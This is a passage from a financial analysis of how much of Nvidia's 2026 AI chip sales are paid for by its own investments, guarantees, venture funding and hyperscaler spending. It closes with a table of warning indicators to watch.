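By August 2026 Nvidia had a different defense. According to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress acknowledged the scale of the support and said some people would call it circular financing, but argued that the labs would become the largest technology companies in history. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them, which she described as a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period.

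That description doesn't fit the first half of the year. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia had about $70 billion in free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after paying for its buildings and equipment. It spent $42.4 billion, or 61% of that, on shares in other companies. Kress may have had a longer period in mind.

She also said that Nvidia was not lending to neoclouds, and that independent lenders still judged every deal on its merits. But when Nvidia promises a neocloud a minimum income, those lenders are judging Nvidia's credit as well as the neocloud's.

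As of July, Nvidia had committed to buy another $25 billion of shares, $18 billion of it by January 2027, though some of the deals depend on conditions. Its guarantees for customers other than OpenAI rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October, based on totals that EconoTimes reported. Some of the increase may come from credit support that Kress announced in August for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for a second, unnamed lab.

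### How much of the money comes back

Kress estimated that AI companies spend about 70% of their venture funding on computing. If half of that spending covers the cost of Nvidia's racks, as in the earlier illustration, Nvidia gets back about 35 cents in sales for each dollar it invests in a lab. The amount is lower for Anthropic, which does much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips. It can be close to a dollar for a neocloud that spends the whole investment on racks, and zero for a supplier.

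Nvidia also rents computing from some of its customers. The neocloud IREN has a $3.4 billion contract, worth about $700 million a year, to provide Nvidia with computing on Blackwell GPUs at its site in Childress, Texas, according to Barchart. As of July, Nvidia had committed $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, with $8 billion due in fiscal 2028. That $8 billion is about 1% of the sales Nvidia forecasts for that year, so its own rentals cannot explain much of its revenue.

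### What customers would buy without the support

Huang and Kress have come close to conceding that some customers would buy less without Nvidia's help. In August, Huang said many of the companies Nvidia helps are not investment grade, meaning rating agencies don't consider them safe borrowers, and lack the track record to raise money cheaply (Outlook Business' *Nvidia's Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*). Kress told analysts that the labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support".

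Nishball and colleagues, who are outside the company, agreed. They wrote that the main limit on AI computing was data center space in 2025 and chip production in early 2026, and that financing had become one of the biggest obstacles by the middle of 2026.

Some investors also treat Nvidia's support as a measure of its sales. The Ohio guarantee came out at $105 billion, after reports of up to $250 billion. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial wrote that the market read the smaller number as "less demand and not less risk" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

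But if one customer buys less, Nvidia doesn't necessarily sell less. It could sell every rack it made in 2026, so the support probably changed who got the racks more than how many Nvidia sold.

Nvidia's sales would reach roughly $847 billion in fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) if they doubled, as its customers' forecasts imply. Nvidia expects to supply only about $741 billion, so it could lose about $106 billion of orders and still sell that much.

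Kress also expected the labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business that year, or about $185 billion. If all of them stopped buying, orders would fall to $662 billion, and Nvidia's sales would be about 11% below its forecast. If only half of their purchases depended on the support, losing those purchases would not push sales below the forecast.

Customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the $847 billion may be too high. If their real needs would raise Nvidia's sales by 85% rather than 100%, losing every supported lab would cut its sales by 19%. Nvidia's support thus had little effect on its total sales in 2026 but could matter considerably by 2028. The labs would probably still buy some chips without that support, since OpenAI raised $80 billion from investors other than Nvidia in one round.

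### Estimating the financed share

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the half-year to July 2026, equal to 24% of its revenue. That is a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue came directly from those investments. About $31 billion went to private companies, including the AI labs. If 35% of that returned as sales, it accounted for about $11 billion, or 6% of Nvidia's revenue.

| Measure | Amount, $ billion | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
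| --- | --- | --- |
| All share purchases, half-year to July 2026 | 42.4 | 24% |
| Purchases of shares in private companies | 31.0 | 17% |
| Part that returns as sales, at 35 cents per dollar | about 11 | 6% |
| Sales to labs with Nvidia's support, fiscal 2028 forecast | about 185 | 25% |

The 6% figure is the best estimate of how much of Nvidia's cash came back to it, but it leaves out sales that Nvidia supported without spending cash. The expected cost of the Ohio guarantee, $12 billion in the earlier illustration, is only a fourteenth of the sales it makes possible.

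Nvidia's promises to rent neoclouds' unsold capacity have a similar effect. If half of the $36 billion in promised rent goes toward hardware, it would pay for about $18 billion of racks. If the promises also cover half of the capacity at each site, lenders will have relied on them to finance sites with $36 billion of racks, or about 8% of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 sales. The neoclouds may buy those racks over several years, though.

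Kress's figure of a quarter includes these indirect effects for labs, but it exaggerates how much Nvidia finances because it counts everything the supported labs will buy, including computing they could pay for out of their own revenue. It also leaves out the neoclouds. Kress said that investment-grade customers, "or those that are backed by one", would use the rest of the computing. Nvidia is itself an investment-grade company, so that group might include neoclouds that depend on Nvidia's promise to rent their capacity.

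Neither figure includes money from other suppliers. Hyperscalers buy some of their Nvidia racks to rent to labs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have funded. Those three companies and Nvidia have provided or promised the labs as much as $178 billion, including money that depends on milestones but excluding Microsoft's earlier investments in OpenAI. If Amazon invests in OpenAI, which then rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company, the sale doesn't look circular in Nvidia's accounts, even though a supplier has paid for it.

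### How much outside investors pay

Investors who sell nothing to the labs provide much of the rest. On the August call, Kress put worldwide venture funding for AI at more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. She offered this as evidence of healthy demand, but it is also evidence that investors rather than users are paying for a lot of computing.

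If AI companies spent 70% of the $400 billion on computing, that would be $280 billion, of which about $140 billion would pay for hardware. Spread over two years, the hardware spending would be $35 billion per half-year, or 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the half-year to July. On the same assumptions, money raised in 2025 would add about $23 billion, raising the share to about a third. If a quarter of the hardware came from Google, Amazon or AMD, the share would fall to about 25%.

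A reasonable range is therefore a fifth to a third of Nvidia's sales. The result depends heavily on how fast the companies spend. If they spent over three years instead of two, the 33% would fall to 22%. The range includes money from Nvidia and the other suppliers, because they took part in the same funding rounds.

This estimate should exclude loans, even though neoclouds buy most of their racks with borrowed money. Lenders expect neoclouds to repay them with rent from tenants, so the tenants' customers or investors pay in the end unless the neocloud defaults, in which case the lender pays.

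### What users pay the labs

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's revenue had passed an annual rate of $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic announced in April that its annual rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. These are large sums from paying customers and have probably grown since, but they are small next to what the labs have agreed to buy.

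If servers account for half of the rent, OpenAI's commitment to about $600 billion of Nvidia servers means about $1.2 trillion in rent. Spread evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, that is about $133 billion a year. If rent takes 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in the earlier illustration, OpenAI needs about $220 billion of revenue a year, 11 times its rate at the end of 2025. These figures exclude rent for the TPUs, Trainium chips and Broadcom accelerators it also plans to use.

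The five-year TPU leases in Anthropic's prospectus are firmer contracts. They average $32 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's annualized revenue in April, and don't include its agreements with cloud companies.

Both labs are betting that their revenue will keep growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in about four months, so the bet is not absurd. But if growth slowed sharply, they would have to raise more money from investors or break contracts that clouds and neoclouds have already built capacity to serve.

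In Nvidia's August results, Huang argued that demand had broadened because several labs were now driving the building boom, compared with one a year earlier. Having several labs reduces the risk from any one lab's failure, but it helps less if investors lose interest in AI labs in general, because the new labs rely on the same kind of investors as the first.

As further evidence of paying users, Kress said that nearly 20 AI start-ups had passed $1 billion in annual revenue, up from 13 in the last quarter of 2025. Their combined revenue is at least about $20 billion a year, roughly what Nvidia takes in every two weeks. Many of these start-ups pay to use the labs' models, so adding their revenue to the labs' would count some of the money twice.

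Ordinary companies that buy Nvidia's systems for their own buildings are the clearest case of end demand, because they usually pay out of their own profits. Kress put these sales at $8 billion to the car industry over 12 months, and $7 billion to finance, manufacturing and health care together. The total is about 5% of Nvidia's revenue over the year to July 2026. Many other companies use Nvidia's chips through cloud providers, and those purchases are harder to trace.

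### Cloud revenue and order backlogs

Nvidia's data center sales for February to October 2026 were about $272 billion. If buyers recover that cost over five years, and hardware accounts for half of the rent, they have to earn about $109 billion a year in rent from those systems.

Cloud revenue is growing by about that much. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud added about $62 billion of annual revenue and Amazon's cloud business about $52 billion, or about $114 billion together. Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds also added revenue.

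The comparison overstates end demand for Nvidia's chips in some ways, because part of the growth came from Google's and Amazon's own chips or from ordinary cloud services, and part came from labs that paid with investors' money. In other ways it understates demand, because hyperscalers use many of Nvidia's racks for search, advertising and other products of their own, and that income doesn't appear in cloud revenue. The figures at least show that clouds are earning some income from the chips they install.

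Backlogs show what customers have signed up to buy later. In August, Kress put the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion. Oracle reported a backlog of $553 billion for the quarter to February 2026 and told investors that demand for AI infrastructure still exceeded supply.

Much of the backlog comes from the same two labs.

| Announced commitment | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI to Oracle | over 300 |
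| OpenAI to Microsoft | 250 |
| OpenAI to Amazon | 138 |
| Anthropic to Google Cloud | 114.5 |
| Anthropic to Amazon | over 100 |
| Anthropic to Microsoft | 30 |
| Total | about 930 |

If the clouds count all of these contracts, and the labs have not renegotiated them, OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost half of the $2 trillion backlog. In January 2026, Microsoft attributed about 45% of its backlog to OpenAI alone. The backlog shows that the labs want a great deal of computing, but a lab can only honor its contracts if its revenue or its investors provide the money. The labs' share of the backlog therefore reflects their own revenue forecasts and is not separate evidence of end demand.

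The other half is more reassuring because it comes from thousands of companies and governments, most of which pay for cloud services out of existing revenue or taxes. However, their contracts also cover storage, databases and other services that don't need AI chips.

### The hyperscalers' own money

Hyperscalers account for more than half of Nvidia's data center sales, and Nvidia has not invested significantly in them. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

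That is more than the companies can pay for from their current business. If the $451 billion of operating cash that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated in 2024 grew 25% a year, it would reach about $705 billion in 2026 and $880 billion in 2027. The fifth company, probably Oracle, generates much less. The group could cover nearly all of its planned spending in 2026, but in 2027 it would need roughly $400 billion from other sources, almost a third of the planned total. Alphabet already spent $9.1 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter of 2026, as 黃 reported.

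The companies can borrow that much because they are among the safest borrowers in the world, but some of Nvidia's sales to them in 2027 will then depend on whether bond investors are willing to lend.

A hyperscaler that spends its own profits on chips is also investing, because it buys them before it knows what AI services will earn. Birmingham, quoted by Gerut, thought Nvidia's price increases were dangerous because nobody yet knew what return its customers were getting.

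In February, Fortune (2026) recounted Huang's answer, which divides the spending into three parts. First, companies are moving ordinary computing from CPUs to GPUs. Second, they are replacing older machine learning with generative AI, for example in choosing advertisements. Huang said lower costs and higher revenue had fully paid for both changes. The third part, AI agents that carry out tasks, is new and will need investment.

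Nvidia publishes no figures for the three parts, so outsiders can't test the claim that the first two pay for themselves. Huang conceded that investors have to fund the third, which he expects to grow fastest. He told analysts in August that an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, so its work would have to be worth a much larger bill to its owner.

### Faked, brought forward or paid for by investors

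Skeptics make three different claims about Nvidia's sales, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The most serious claim is that the demand is fake, with Nvidia's customers buying chips they don't want. The steep rise in chip rents in 2026 is strong evidence against this, and Kress said every cloud Nvidia supplies was using its chips fully. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that hyperscalers had Vera Rubin in production within about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Hyperscalers also rent extra capacity from neoclouds, which they would not do if their own chips were idle. The SEC's inquiry and the weaknesses in Nvidia's controls are reasons to keep checking, but nothing public so far suggests its customers don't want its products.

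A second claim is that the demand is real but comes too early, as it did when Lucent lent carriers the money to buy equipment years before they needed it. Nvidia's financing certainly speeds up construction. Kress expected the neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. The shortage also encourages customers to order early. Amazon, for example, has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Prices will rise in February 2027, which gives buyers a reason to take delivery before then.

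Customers are using the racks they received in 2026, so those racks did not come too early. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported worries that AI services would not earn enough to justify the spending, while Nvidia's executives cited $500 billion of expected sales of its newest chips by the end of 2026. Nvidia's data center sales, which include networking and older chips, totaled about $465 billion between February 2025 and October 2026, so the orders turned into deliveries. But some orders for 2027 and 2028 will disappear if customers have asked several suppliers for the same capacity, or if they expect the shortage to last longer than it does.

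The evidence favors the remaining claim, that the demand is real but investors pay for much of it. Labs and start-ups use the chips heavily and have paying customers, but their spending commitments are many times their revenue. Investors and suppliers probably pay for a fifth to a third of Nvidia's sales, not counting what hyperscalers spend from their own profits ahead of any return. Nvidia's own cash probably pays for about 6% of its sales.

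One objection is that investors pay for the early growth of almost every new industry. Kress made a version of this argument when she said that the labs were short of computing, not customers, so more chips would bring in more revenue. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 supports her claim. But this is a prediction, and the people who make it most often are selling the chips. Investor-funded sales will come to reflect end demand if the labs' revenue catches up with the rent they pay for computing; otherwise, they will look premature in hindsight.

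Buyers other than hyperscalers need financing. Tunguz read the rise in Nvidia's receivables as a sign of this, but the rise came from longer payment terms that Nvidia gave to customers with good credit.

### Figures to watch

| Figure | Most recent value | What would raise doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rents for older chips | $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026 | A steady fall while new capacity opens |
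| Labs' revenue compared with their rent | Anthropic's annual revenue was over $30 billion in April 2026, and its TPU leases average $32 billion a year | Slower revenue growth as the leases start |
| Share of cloud backlogs from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to about half | A rising share |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending compared with their cash flow | Alphabet burned $9.1 billion in July to September 2026 | More borrowing while cloud growth slows |
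| Nvidia's share purchases compared with its revenue | 24% in the half-year to July 2026 | A share well above 7% in the half-year to January 2027 |
| Nvidia's payments under guarantees | None by October 25, 2026 | Any large payment |

The 7% is the $18 billion Nvidia had already committed for the half-year, divided by the revenue it expects. Its delayed report for the October quarter should show how much of the $18 billion it has spent.

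Rents are likely to be the earliest warning sign, because they change every week and don't depend on any company's accounting. Payments under guarantees would come last, because by the time Nvidia had to make one, a customer would already have stopped paying its rent, and Nvidia would probably have recorded the revenue from that customer's racks years before.
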